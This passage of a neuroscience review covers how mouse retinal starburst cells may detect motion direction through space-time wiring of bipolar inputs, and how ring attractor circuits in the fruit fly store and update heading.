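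Kim and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which the delay occurs before the signal reaches the starburst cell. Some types of bipolar cell respond later than others. If the late types contact the branch near the cell body and the early types contact it farther out, outward motion will reach the late inputs first and the early ones afterwards, so their signals will coincide. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement "space-time wiring specificity".

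All three mechanisms could operate in the same cell, so evidence for one does not rule out the others. But only the bipolar timing hypothesis requires different types of bipolar cell to contact different parts of the branch, which a reconstruction can test. Kim and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis they set out to test, although their abstract describes the reconstruction as a search for clues.

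### Tracing cells with volunteers

Kim and colleagues reused the image block that Briggman and colleagues had recorded. Software divided the images into fragments. Part-time workers whom the laboratory had trained for 40 to 50 hours joined the fragments into neurons, as did volunteers playing an online game called EyeWire.

An EyeWire player received a cube of images, 256 volume elements on each side, with part of one neuron already coloured, and had to colour the rest of that neuron inside the cube. Since nobody knew the correct answer in advance, the game gave high scores to players who agreed with others working on the same cube, typically five to ten people. A vote among them decided which fragments belonged to the neuron. The consensus was much more accurate than any individual player, but laboratory experts could overrule it when a reconstructed cell looked wrong.

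The volunteers worked only on the starburst cells. The axons of the bipolar cells stained poorly and had irregular shapes, so neither volunteers nor experts could follow them reliably within such small cubes. Paid workers instead traced them in pieces of the image block about a hundred times larger. The team reconstructed 79 Off starburst cells, which it estimated to be more than half of those in the block, and the axons of 195 Off bipolar cells.

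### Contact area instead of synapses

Briggman and colleagues had recognised starburst outputs in this block by their shape, but nobody had a reliable way to do the same for bipolar outputs. Kim and colleagues therefore used the area of contact between each bipolar axon and each starburst cell as an indirect measure of connection. This is risky because many contacts between starburst and ganglion cells had turned out to be incidental.

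The team sorted the bipolar axons into five known types, BC1, BC2, BC3a, BC3b and BC4, by their size and their depth in the inner plexiform layer. To check the sorting, it confirmed that the cells of each type were spaced fairly regularly across the retina, as anatomists expect of a genuine type. BC2 and BC3a touched the starburst cells most. The team averaged the contact area over pairs of cells at similar distances and found that BC2 contacts were concentrated near the starburst cell body and BC3a contacts farther out.

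The depth of the starburst branches does not fully explain this pattern. The branches sink slightly deeper into the layer between about 20 and 80 micrometres from the cell body, which brings them closer to the level where BC3a axons end. Kim and colleagues calculated how much contact to expect if cells touched in proportion to how much of their surface lay at the same depth. They found that the slope of the branches was too slight to explain how steeply BC2 contact fell with distance. BC3b and BC4 also lie at about the same depth as BC3a, yet they touched the starburst cells much less.

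BC4 responds later than BC2. If depth alone had determined the contacts, BC4 would have supplied much of the outer part of the branch, and its late responses would have favoured inward motion. The contacts therefore seem to follow some preference for particular cell types, although this does not establish that the contacts are synapses.

Kim and colleagues took the timing from two earlier imaging studies by other laboratories, one of calcium inside bipolar axons and the other of glutamate around them. Together, the studies indicated that BC2 responds 50 to 100 milliseconds later than BC3a. Combined with the anatomy, this lag gives the arrangement that the hypothesis requires, if each type's timing in the imaging experiments also holds during motion and where the type contacts starburst branches.

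### The model

Kim and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that such an arrangement could produce an outward preference. The model treats the branch as a line. Its output O at time t is

O(t) = [ ∬ W(x, t − t′) I(x, t′) dx dt′ ]₊

Here I(x, t′) is the light stimulus at position x and time t′. The filter W gives the weight of light at each position and delay. The brackets with the plus sign denote rectification, which sets negative values to zero. Without rectification, an object crossing the whole branch would produce the same total response in either direction, though the timing of the response would differ.

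The filter is the sum of two parts:

W(x, t) = Uₛ(x) vₛ(t) + Uₜ(x) vₜ(t)

The subscript s marks the sustained input from BC2, and t marks the transient input from BC3a. Each U describes how strongly that cell type contacts the branch at each distance from the cell body, so the team could estimate it from the contact areas. Each v describes how that cell type's response changes over time after a flash of light.

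Each part of the sum is "space-time separable", meaning a function of position multiplied by a function of time. A single separable filter responds equally strongly to stripes drifting in either direction. Adding two that are offset in both space and time can produce a preference for one direction. The combined filter responds more strongly when the stimulus passes the two groups of inputs in the order and at the speed that make their responses coincide.

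The two time courses differ in shape as well as delay. BC2's response rises and then falls back to zero, while BC3a's rises briefly and then dips below its resting level, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a drop in glutamate release below the usual rate. The model resembles the Hassenstein-Reichardt scheme without the dip and the Barlow-Levick scheme with only the dip. Kim and colleagues expected the full model to be more selective than either version because it amplifies preferred motion and suppresses null motion.

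The model shows that the proposed wiring and timing could be sufficient, but Kim and colleagues made no recordings of their own to test whether starburst branches work this way.

### Which speeds a fixed lag favours

A mechanism with a fixed lag works best at speeds that match the lag. Suppose, for illustration, that the late inputs lie 40 micrometres closer to the cell body than the early ones. With a lag of 100 milliseconds, the two signals coincide if an object moving outward covers the 40 micrometres in 100 milliseconds, a speed of 0.4 millimetres per second. With a lag of 50 milliseconds, the matching speed is 0.8 millimetres per second.

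The gap between the arrival of the two signals, for a lag of 100 milliseconds, changes with speed as follows:

| Speed (mm/s) | Time to cover 40 µm (ms) | Gap, outward motion (ms) | Gap, inward motion (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 400 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 80 | 120 |

At 2 millimetres per second, the travel time is so short that the lag makes up most of the gap in both directions, so the two gaps are similar. At 0.1 millimetres per second, both gaps are long, and brief signals would hardly overlap in either direction.

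Even at the matching speed, adding the signals gives only a moderate preference. Stripes that repeat every 320 micrometres and drift at 0.4 millimetres per second make each input rise and fall once every 800 milliseconds. The 100-millisecond lag and the 40-micrometre distance each shift a response by an eighth of a cycle. During outward motion the shifts cancel, and two waves of height 1 add up to a wave of height 2. During inward motion the shifts add, so the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart and their sum has a height of about 1.4. Dividing the difference between these heights by their sum gives a direction index of about 0.17, where 0 means no preference and 1 means no response to inward motion. A threshold at the output of the branch could increase the index.

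Kim and colleagues also proposed an experiment that could separate delays before and after the bipolar synapse. A physiologist would record from the starburst cell body while flashing light at different distances along a branch. Responses to more distant flashes should arrive later if conduction within the branch causes most of the delay, and sooner if differences between bipolar cells do.

### The same arrangement in the On pathway

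If differences in bipolar cell timing matter for detecting motion, On starburst cells should have a similar arrangement. *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs in Parallel On and Off* (Greene, Kim and Seung, 2016) looked for it in the same image block, using 77 On starburst cells and the axons of 271 On bipolar cells.

They first had to sort the bipolar cells into types. They used fine differences in depth to divide BC5 into three types, which they named BC5t, BC5i and BC5o. Each type covered the retina with little overlap between neighbouring cells, which supports the division. BC7 contacted starburst branches mainly near the cell body, while BC5t and BC5i contacted them at intermediate distances. BC5o made much less contact.

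Depth predicted most of this pattern, unlike in the Off pathway. Contacts from BC7, BC5t and BC5i matched the prediction except near the branch tips, where there were fewer than expected. BC6 was an exception because it rarely touched starburst branches even at depths where it could. The main arrangement in the On pathway could therefore arise because the branches pass through levels occupied by different bipolar cells, with little selection among the cells at each level. This arrangement could still help detect motion if the cells at different levels respond differently.

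Greene and colleagues had weaker evidence for that difference. They relied on a general rule that bipolar cells ending near the middle of the inner plexiform layer give transient responses and those ending near its edges give sustained ones. By this rule, BC7 should be sustained and BC5 transient. They acknowledged that one published study conflicted with the rule. Their result extends the hypothesis to a second pathway, but it comes from the same retina as the first result and again uses contact area in place of synapses.

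### Checking the contacts against synapses

In *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2016) treated another mouse retina with a conventional stain that made synapses visible. They traced back from the inhibitory synapses on a ganglion cell to four starburst cells, two On and two Off, and marked the synapses along the starburst cells' branches. Inputs from bipolar cells lay mostly on the inner two thirds of each branch, and outputs lay mostly on the outer third. Inputs from other amacrine cells lay only on the innermost third.

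In the On pathway, the synapses matched the pattern Greene and colleagues had inferred from contacts, with BC7 connecting mainly near the cell body and the BC5 types farther out. But Ding and colleagues cited recordings in which BC7 responded transiently, while the hypothesis requires it to be the sustained input.

The Off pathway fitted less well. All five Off types made synapses on the starburst cells, but most of the synapses came from BC1, BC2 and BC3a. BC1 and BC3a occupied different parts of the branch, but BC2 overlapped with both. Whatever BC2's timing, this overlap should weaken a mechanism that depends on keeping early and late inputs apart. Ding and colleagues suggested that starburst branches may simply connect to the bipolar cells available at their depth. Comparing the two studies type by type requires some care, because Kim and colleagues had swapped the names BC1 and BC2 relative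 to an earlier reconstruction.

The four cells provide better evidence of whether a contact is a synapse than the 79 Off starburst cells that Kim and colleagues used. Four is a small sample by comparison, but a larger one reduces only the random error in contact area.

The synapses also provided evidence about the explanation based on inhibition. Some theorists had proposed that starburst branches pointing in opposite directions select each other as partners. Ding and colleagues found that most connected branches did point in roughly opposite directions. They also measured the angles wherever the outer part of one starburst branch passed within a micrometre of another starburst cell. The distribution of these angles was statistically indistinguishable from the distribution at the synapses. The positions of the cells could therefore explain why connected branches tended to point in opposite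 directions, even if the branches did not select each other.

### Eye size and the position of inhibition

Ding and colleagues also compared their mouse cells with an older reconstruction of a rabbit starburst cell. In the rabbit, neighbouring starburst cells connect mostly near the tips of their branches. The team related this difference from the mouse to eye size. The rabbit's eye has about five times the diameter of the mouse's, so one degree of the visual field covers about 150 micrometres of rabbit retina and 30 micrometres of mouse retina. An object moving at 10 degrees per second therefore crosses the rabbit retina at 1.5 millimetres per second and the mouse retina at 0.3 millimetres per second.

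Ganglion cells in mice and rabbits respond to similar speeds in degrees of visual angle per second, so the mouse circuit has to detect much slower movement across the retina. To test whether the position of inhibition could explain this, the team simulated a starburst cell surrounded by six others. Placing the cell bodies 145 micrometres apart reproduced the mouse wiring, with inhibition near the cell body. Increasing the spacing to 200 micrometres moved the inhibition outward, as in the rabbit.

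Both versions preferred outward motion at speeds above 0.5 millimetres per second. At lower speeds the preference weakened in the rabbit version, because inhibition from the neighbours and excitation from the bipolar cells no longer overlapped enough in time to suppress the response to inward motion. In the mouse version, inhibition and excitation arrive closer together on the branch, so they still overlapped at low speeds and the preference persisted down to 0.1 millimetres per second.

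The team tested the prediction for the mouse by filling starburst cells with a calcium-sensitive dye and moving bars across living retinas. As predicted, the branches remained selective at speeds down to at least 0.1 millimetres per second. Blocking inhibition with a drug reduced selectivity, particularly at high contrast. The drug also reduced selectivity when the moving stimulus covered only the area of a single starburst cell. In earlier experiments on rabbits, the same drug did not abolish selectivity for a stimulus confined in this way, which would be expected if inhibition reaches rabbit cells farther out.

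*The vertebrate retina*, a review of how retinal circuits evolved, ranks the comparison among the most compelling studies of how computation evolves in nervous systems. But the anatomical data for the rabbit are limited, because Ding and colleagues took the synapse positions from about half the branches of a single Off starburst cell. Their calcium imaging confirmed the prediction for the mouse, but they did not test whether moving the inhibition in a living retina changes the preferred speed. With only two species, the effect of eye size is also hard to separate from the effects of other differences between mice and rabbits.

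The simulation by Ding and colleagues is also relevant to the bipolar timing hypothesis. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst* notes that the simulation contained only one type of bipolar cell, so it produced an outward preference without any difference in timing between bipolar types. The position of the bipolar inputs still mattered, because the simulated cell preferred inward motion when the team spread them evenly along the branch. Rabbit starburst cells receive bipolar input along the whole branch and still prefer outward motion, so that result cannot apply unchanged to every species.

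### Early measurements of bipolar timing

Physiologists meanwhile tested whether the bipolar inputs to starburst cells differ in timing. Direct electrical recordings from On bipolar cells gave little sign of a difference, with similar time courses in BC7 and the BC5 types, according to *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites* (Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues, 2022).

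Other groups recorded the currents that bipolar cells produce in starburst cells, with conflicting results that Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues (2023) describe in *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells*. One group found large differences between inputs at different distances, mainly in Off cells, while another group recording from On cells did not. An electrode in the cell body measures currents from distant parts of a thin branch poorly, and it cannot show exactly where each input arrives.

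Sensors that fluoresce when they bind glutamate avoid some of these problems. In surveys that used small spots of light, most On bipolar types had similar timing, and so did most Off types. Hanson and colleagues had also found evidence that bipolar timing isn't necessary, because starburst output stayed directional without bipolar input as long as the starburst cells could still inhibit one another.

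Ganglion cells, the next stage of the circuit, may use a related arrangement. *Spatiotemporally Asymmetric Excitation Supports Mammalian Retinal Motion Sensitivity* (Matsumoto, Briggman and Yonehara, 2019) combined recordings, imaging and reconstruction to study ganglion cells that respond to increases in light and prefer one direction of motion. It found that inputs with different time courses are offset along the cell's preferred axis. This makes the general idea more plausible, but ganglion cells could use such an arrangement even if starburst branches do not.

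### Sustained and transient input on the same branch

Srivastava and colleagues measured glutamate along individual branches of On starburst cells, so they could compare near and far inputs without first identifying the bipolar cells. They placed the fluorescent sensor in the starburst cells and shone a stationary spot of light, 200 micrometres across, on the retina for two seconds.

At each site they divided the size of the response during the last second of the spot by its initial peak, so 1 would mean a fully sustained response and 0 would mean the response had disappeared by then. The ratio averaged 0.33 near the cell body and 0.16 farther out, across 20 branches from four mice. In a larger sample, with the sensor in many overlapping starburst cells, the values were 0.34 and 0.21. The team also imaged BC7 endings and found sustained release there. They could not put the sensor into the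 BC5 types, so they did not confirm that these cells were the source of the transient signals.

The responses at near and far sites started after similar delays and rose at similar rates. This contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, in which one input is a delayed copy of the other. Sustained near input and transient far input can still favour outward motion, because the near input is still active when the object reaches the far sites. During inward motion, much of the far response has faded by the time the object arrives near the cell body.

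A rough estimate from the measured values uses one near and one far input, each with a peak of 1 because the measured peaks were about the same size at all distances. During slow outward motion, the far peak adds to the remaining near response, for a total of 1.33. During inward motion, the near peak adds to the remaining far response, for a total of 1.16. The direction index is only about 0.07, although the actual branch combines many inputs and may amplify the difference.

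The example also shows why the effect depends on the stimulus. The object has to stay over the first group of inputs until it has activated the second. A bar 400 micrometres wide covers a given point for about 2.7 seconds at 0.15 millimetres per second, but for only 0.2 seconds at 2 millimetres per second. At the faster speed, sustained and transient responses have little time to diverge.

Srivastava and colleagues studied this dependence with a simulated branch. They first estimated how often the bipolar cells released packets of glutamate, with steady rates of about three per second near the cell body and one per second farther out. They used these release patterns as input and placed the synapses according to the anatomy. The difference between the near and far inputs improved selectivity mainly at speeds below 0.5 millimetres per second. Swapping the two patterns made the branch prefer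 inward motion, and giving all the inputs the same pattern sharply reduced selectivity. Living starburst branches are strongly selective from about 0.1 to 2 millimetres per second, so the difference in input cannot account for the upper part of that range on its own.

The choice of stimulus helps explain the earlier negative results. The difference between near and far inputs was clearest for spots larger than 200 micrometres, while the surveys that found similar timing had used spots only about as large as a bipolar cell's receptive field, the area of the retina where light affects the cell. Srivastava and colleagues also found no significant difference when they used white noise, a rapidly flickering random pattern. They concluded that the timing of bipolar input probably contributes little when the retina receives continuous, rapidly changing stimulation.

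### Timing during motion

The experiments with stationary spots left open whether bipolar cells have the same timing when an object moves. A flash covers a cell's receptive field all at once, whereas a moving object enters from one side. *Center-surround interactions underlie bipolar cell motion sensitivity in the mouse retina* reports that some bipolar inputs to On starburst cells respond differently to different patterns of motion, for example by releasing more glutamate for an expanding stimulus than for a shrinking one. The bipolar timing hypothesis originally assumed that each input has the same time course for outward and inward motion.

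Gaynes and colleagues therefore measured glutamate at On and Off starburst branches during both flashes and movement. Their bars started well outside the receptive fields and crossed the whole field of view, which reduces the asymmetry that can occur when an object appears inside a receptive field. They sorted sites with similar responses into seven groups of On inputs and six of Off inputs.

The groups that responded latest to a flash tended to respond earliest to a moving bar. The correlation between the two delays was −0.98. Some groups began to release glutamate before the bar reached the cell's position. Gaynes and colleagues traced this to receptive field size. A cell with a wide receptive field responds early because the bar reaches the edge of the field long before it reaches the middle.

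This effect can exceed the lag that Kim and colleagues used. If the edge of a receptive field lies 200 micrometres from its centre, a bar moving at 0.5 millimetres per second takes 400 milliseconds to travel between them. At the same speed, a lag of 50 to 100 milliseconds corresponds to only 25 to 50 micrometres of travel. A difference of that size between two receptive fields could cancel or reverse the lag measured with flashes.

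The near-perfect correlation is between averages for a small number of groups. Two of the On groups had much wider receptive fields than most of the others and may account for much of the correlation. Even so, the result shows that the timing of a bipolar cell's response to a flash is a poor guide to when it will respond to a moving object.

To estimate how much the recorded inputs could contribute to selectivity, Gaynes and colleagues built a computer model of a starburst cell and searched, through repeated rounds of random changes and selection, for the arrangement of inputs that gave the strongest outward preference. When the search could also set the bipolar cells' responses, the direction index reached 0.37. With the recorded responses, the best index was 0.17 for On cells and 0.21 for Off cells. When all inputs had the same recorded time course, it fell to 0.05 and 0.07.

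The best arrangements again had sustained inputs near the cell body and transient ones farther out, which agrees with the pattern that Srivastava and colleagues measured in On cells. This arrangement contributed more in the model than a simple comparison of two inputs would suggest. But the values are upper limits, because the program could place each group of inputs wherever it worked best, and real starburst branches do not separate the bipolar types so cleanly. Gaynes and colleagues concluded that starburst cells need additional mechanisms to reach the selectivity that physiologists observe.

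### What remains of the hypothesis

The evidence no longer supports a simple lag between otherwise similar inputs. Srivastava and colleagues found nearly equal delays at near and far sites along On branches, and Gaynes and colleagues found that delays measured with flashes do not carry over to motion. Kim and colleagues included both the lag and the difference between sustained and transient responses in their model, and the latter has held up better.

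For On starburst cells, the case rests on reconstructions and glutamate imaging. In reconstructions of two retinas, BC7 contacts the branches near the cell body and the BC5 types contact them farther out, though the synapses were visible in only one of the two. Imaging shows that the near input is more sustained when the stimulus is large and lasts long enough. For Off cells, the synapses of different types overlapped more. Gaynes and colleagues recorded different time courses in the Off cells' inputs but did not establish where on the branch each input arrives.

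The contribution of the difference in bipolar timing to direction selectivity is also still inferred from models. Neither Srivastava and colleagues nor Gaynes and colleagues removed that difference from a living retina while leaving the rest of the circuit unchanged. The experiments with directly activated starburst cells show that the branches can be selective without it. They do not show how much it adds during ordinary vision, because inhibition and the properties of the branch could compensate for its absence.

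Studies suggest that primates have an arrangement similar to the one in mice. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* reports recordings showing that macaque starburst cells are also direction-selective. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst* then combined a reconstruction of the macaque cell with a computer model. Midget bipolar cells provide sustained input along the whole length of the branch. In the outer part of the branch, about half the bipolar inputs come from DB4 and DB5 cells, which are transient.

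The macaque arrangement is less orderly than the original hypothesis requires, because sustained and transient inputs mix in the outer part of the branch. In the model, this arrangement still favoured outward motion, as did the delay within the branch. The difference in bipolar timing contributed most when large objects moved slowly, as in the mouse simulations. The macaque model assigned time courses to bipolar cells by type, so it too depends on whether those time courses hold at the starburst synapses during motion.

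## Theory and recordings that predicted the wiring of the fly's heading circuit

When Briggman and colleagues began tracing neurons in the retina, physiologists still had several explanations for the same recordings. Researchers studying the fly's sense of heading had one leading explanation, the ring attractor, which theorists had developed in the 1990s to explain the activity of cells in rat brains. It required particular connections between particular cell types.

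### How a ring attractor stores a heading

Each head-direction cell in a rat fires most when the animal faces a particular direction, which differs from cell to cell. The cells keep their tuning in the dark, when the rat can track its heading only from its own movements. A network that stores a heading must represent one direction at a time, hold it without outside input, and change it smoothly as the animal turns.

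In a ring attractor, neurons are connected in a ring, ordered by the direction each one represents, though they do not have to lie in a physical ring. Neighbours excite each other, and all neurons inhibit those farther away, directly or through other cells. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) explains that local excitation keeps a patch of neurons active after the input ends, while broad inhibition stops the activity from spreading round the whole ring. Together they produce a single bump of activity whose position represents the heading.

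A simple version of the model describes the firing rate of each neuron:

τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + [ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ + b + Iᵢ ]₊

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, and τ sets how quickly the rate changes. The weight Wᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron j on neuron i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The constant b is a background input that all neurons share, and Iᵢ is any extra input to neuron i, such as a signal from a landmark. As in the starburst model, the brackets with the plus sign set negative values to zero.

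For example, suppose that each neuron in a ring of eight excites its two neighbours with a weight of 0.5 and inhibits the other five with a weight of −0.5, and that b is 2. If three adjacent neurons fire at rates of 3, 5 and 3, the middle one receives 0.5 × (3 + 3) + 2 = 5, which is the rate it already has. Each of its neighbours receives 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 + 2 = 3, so their rates do not change either. The next neuron on each side receives 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × (5 + 3) + 2 = −0.5 and stays silent. The bump therefore sustains itself, and it could be centred on any of the eight neurons.

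The bump moves only if the input favours one side. In this example, an extra input of 0.6 is enough to make the silent neuron just ahead of the bump fire. That neuron then inhibits the one at the rear, and the bump moves forward one position and stays there when the extra input ends. To track turns, a ring attractor needs a source of one-sided input that arrives beside the bump wherever the bump is.

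*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) credits the theory to Skaggs and colleagues (1995) and Zhang (1996). The 1995 model included "rotation cells" that push the activity to one side when the animal turns. Such a model is hard to test in mammals because their head-direction cells are spread over several brain areas and are not arranged by preferred direction. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between these cells.

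### The activity bump in the compass neurons

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) found activity in the fly that looked like the theorists' bump. They fixed a fly's head in place and let it walk on a 6-millimetre foam ball floating on air. When the fly turned on the ball, a curved display covering 270 degrees around it rotated the scene the opposite way, as if the fly were turning in a real place. The compass neurons contained a fluorescent calcium indicator, and the researchers used a two-photon microscope to film the neurons' dendrites in the ring of the ellipsoid body.

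When the display showed a single bright stripe, one sector of the ring was active, and this bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned. The bump was about 82 degrees wide at half its height. Its position reliably indicated the stripe's direction, but with an offset that differed between flies and sometimes between trials with the same fly. The neurons therefore could not be a fixed map of the visual field, because in such a map a stripe in front of the fly would always activate the same sector.

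Seelig and Jayaraman used more complicated scenes to check whether the bump represented heading or just the visible stripe. A scene with many stripes still produced one bump of about the same width. So did a scene with two identical stripes, although the bump occasionally switched from one alignment to the other. If the bump had been part of a map of visual features, more features would have produced more activity.

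The bump followed landmarks when they conflicted with the fly's own movements. The researchers suddenly shifted the stripe by 60 or 120 degrees, 50 times in all across six flies. The bump usually moved by a similar amount, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly. When they changed how far the scene rotated for a given turn of the ball, the bump moved with the scene in most cases.

In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, but errors accumulated, and it often did not move when the turns were small or slow. When the fly stood still in the dark, the network kept the last heading, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. The calcium signal could fade almost completely and then reappear in the expected wedges when the fly moved again. Slow decay of the calcium indicator cannot explain this persistence, because its signal falls within about 0.4 seconds.

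All these properties fit a ring attractor, but Seelig and Jayaraman pointed out that nobody knew how the compass neurons were connected. Individual cells can sustain their own activity through internal chemistry and ion channels, so persistent activity alone does not show that the neurons excite one another. The compass neurons might also copy a heading that another circuit computes.

### Forcing the bump to jump

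In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested these alternatives by creating bumps artificially. This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied the retina. The flies flew while tethered, and their compass neurons contained both a light-sensitive channel and the calcium indicator. The team could therefore activate a small part of the ring with a strong laser while imaging the rest with a weaker one.

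As the artificial bump grew, the existing one shrank and disappeared. After the team switched off the stimulation, the new bump settled at a natural height and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the compass neurons had only been copying a heading from elsewhere, the original bump should have returned. Its disappearance also counts against the idea that the bump lasts only because individual cells sustain their own activity.

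The new bump might have eliminated the old one by blocking the sensory input that sustained it, rather than by suppressing it directly. To test this, Kim and colleagues stimulated two places at once, holding the laser power constant at one and raising it at the other. Above a certain power, the stronger bump always suppressed the weaker one, even though the laser was still stimulating the weaker one. The bumps therefore seemed to suppress each other through connections within the network.

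After stimulation, the bump drifted gradually through neighbouring positions, which suggests that nearby compass neurons excite one another, directly or through other cells. In a simple winner-take-all network, where every group of neurons inhibits every other without exciting its neighbours, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear somewhere distant.

### Uniform or distance-dependent inhibition

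A ring attractor can use different patterns of inhibition. Kim and colleagues compared two extremes. In the "local" model, excitation reaches only nearby neurons and inhibition is equally strong everywhere else. In the "global" model, the connection between two neurons follows a cosine:

W(d) = −J₀ + J₁ cos d

Here d is the angle between the directions that the two neurons represent, J₀ is the strength of the uniform part of the inhibition, and J₁ is the strength of the part that depends on distance. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0, so the weight is −J₀. At 180 degrees the cosine is −1, so the weight is −J₀ − J₁, and inhibition is strongest between neurons that represent opposite directions. Both models can produce a single persistent bump of the observed width, so the earlier recordings could not distinguish them.

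Sudden shifts of a visual landmark did not clearly distinguish the models either. When the landmark moved a short way, the bump usually slid to its new position through the wedges in between. After a longer shift, it was more likely to vanish and reappear at the new position. Both models predict some mixture of the two responses, depending on how strong and wide the visual input is.

The team therefore replaced the landmark with light stimulation to control the input. They created a bump in one 22.5-degree sector, then stimulated another sector 90 or 180 degrees away and measured the laser power needed to make the bump jump. The global model predicts that a 180-degree jump needs more power, because the new bump has to overcome stronger inhibition. The local model predicts the same threshold at both distances.

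Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the two thresholds (p = 0.10). This does not prove that the thresholds are equal, since a small experiment can miss a modest difference. But the input that caused a jump was weaker than the global model required, and it matched the local model. When the team simulated models between the two extremes, only those with narrow excitation reproduced jumps in response to such weak, narrow inputs.

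The experiment showed how one part of the ring affects another overall, but not which cells are responsible. A compass neuron could inhibit distant compass neurons through interneurons in the bridge, ring neurons in the ellipsoid body, or both. According to Singer's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, Jayaraman, who co-wrote the study, thought uniform inhibition would be easy for biology to produce because "everything is inhibited by everything else".

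### The geometry of the shift

Kim and colleagues' experiments explain how the ring could hold a bump in place, but not how a turn moves it. In their tethered flying flies, the bump rarely followed turns in the dark, perhaps because tethering deprived the flies of normal feedback from the halteres, the small organs that sense rotation in flight. Two studies of walking flies, both published on 22 May 2017, proposed that the shifting neurons move the bump. They were *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, by Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, and *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila*, by Green, Adachi and colleagues.

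The proposal follows from how the two cell types divide the ring. The compass neurons divide it into 16 wedges of 22.5 degrees, and the shifting neurons divide it into 8 tiles of 45 degrees. Because the compass neurons map the whole ring onto each half of the bridge, one bump in the ellipsoid body produces a bump in each half.

The shifting neurons carry this activity back to the ring, offset in a direction that depends on their side of the bridge. Viewed from behind the fly, those from the left side end one step clockwise of the compass neurons that serve the same glomerulus, and those from the right side end one step anticlockwise.

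Green and colleagues give an example with simplified numbering. A bump in tile 5 activates the shifting neurons of glomerulus 5 on both sides of the bridge. Those on the right send their output to tile 4, and those on the left to tile 6. If both groups are equally active, their effects balance and the bump stays in tile 5. When the fly turns right, the right-hand group becomes more active and excites the compass neurons in tile 4, so the bump moves anticlockwise. The bump in the bridge then moves to glomerulus 4 on both sides, and the cycle repeats for as long as the turn continues. A left turn moves the bump clockwise by the same process.

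The size of the offset also fits the width of the bump. An 82-degree bump extends 41 degrees to either side of its center, so input from a tile 45 degrees away arrives near its edge, where a little extra excitation can activate silent neurons. The shifting neurons get their activity from the bump, so their input stays beside it as it moves. The bump moves opposite to the fly, just as a compass needle turns relative to the person holding it.

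### Testing the shift

Turner-Evans and colleagues listed three assumptions behind the proposal. The shifting neurons on the two sides of the bridge must respond to turns in opposite directions, their activity must form a bump that reflects the heading, and they must be connected with the compass neurons.

To test the response to turns, they imaged the noduli, a pair of small structures where the shifting neurons also have branches. Neurons from the right side of the bridge project to the left nodulus, and those from the left side project to the right, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. The difference in activity between the noduli followed the fly's turning speed in the dark, with an average correlation of 0.65 across ten flies, and was largely unrelated to its forward walking speed. Electrical recordings from 12 single neurons also showed that the two groups prefer opposite turn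 directions. On average, the neurons fired 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way.

Green and colleagues found a matching difference between the two sides of the bridge in the shifting neurons but not in the compass neurons. The difference also appeared when the fly saw the visual motion of a turn without turning. The signal therefore seems to combine visual information with information about the fly's movement.

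The team then reduced the output of the shifting neurons with a protein that blocks transmitter release when the flies are warmed. In the dark, the warmed flies' bump no longer consistently followed their turns. When the flies could see a bar, the team found no consistent impairment. The shift model predicts this difference, because a landmark can still set the bump's position when the fly cannot track its own turns. At a higher temperature the bump became dim or blurred, so the shifting neurons may also help sustain it.

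In another experiment, Green and colleagues activated shifting neurons in one or two glomeruli and watched the compass neurons. The bump moved to the position next to the stimulated glomerulus, on the side the anatomy predicted. This is strong evidence that the shifting neurons can move the bump in the proposed direction. It does not show whether they do so through direct synapses, and Green and colleagues describe the excitation as "direct or indirect".

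The study also found that the shifting neurons came in two subtypes, P-EN1 and P-EN2, a distinction the rat models had not included. During a turn, P-EN1 activity was strongest at the leading edge of the compass bump, as the model requires, and began before the bump moved. P-EN2 activity was strongest at the trailing edge and appeared later. Green and colleagues suggested that P-EN1 might start the movement and P-EN2 stop it, or that P-EN2 might have a different function altogether. They could not separate the subtypes' roles in their interventions because each fly line they used contained a mixture of both.

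Inside the ellipsoid body, both subtypes of shifting neuron, P-EN1 and P-EN2, had a single sharp peak of activity that overlapped with the compass bump. From the signals in the bridge, Green and colleagues had expected a broad peak for P-EN1 and a broad dip for P-EN2. Other neurons may therefore modify the shifting neurons' activity at their endings in the ellipsoid body.

### Stimulating one cell type and imaging another

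Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested connections between cell types more widely. For each of 70 pairs of cell types, they put a light-sensitive channel in one type and a calcium indicator in the other, removed the brain from the fly, stimulated the first type with light flashes and filmed the second type's response. Some pairs were controls in which the two types' branches do not overlap, which showed how large a response could arise without a direct connection. When they saw a large response, they used drugs to check that it depended on synapses and to narrow down the transmitter.

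The results supported part of the shift model. Stimulating P-EN1 neurons excited the compass neurons, as expected. Both types of ring neuron tested inhibited the compass neurons, which is consistent with a role in the broad inhibition. One of those types also received excitation from P-EG neurons, which run from the bridge to the ring, so it could inhibit the compass neurons in response to activity in the circuit itself.

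The connection in the other direction was missing, as stimulating the compass neurons produced no significant response in any of the five other types of columnar neuron tested in the bridge, including the shifting neurons. Blocking much of the inhibition with a drug made no difference, so strong inhibition was probably not hiding a response. The compass neurons did strongly activate the Delta7 interneurons, which mildly excited the shifting neurons and inhibited the compass neurons. Turner-Evans and colleagues had earlier seen shifting neurons respond when compass neurons were stimulated more strongly, and Franconville and colleagues suggested that this signal might have passed through Delta7.

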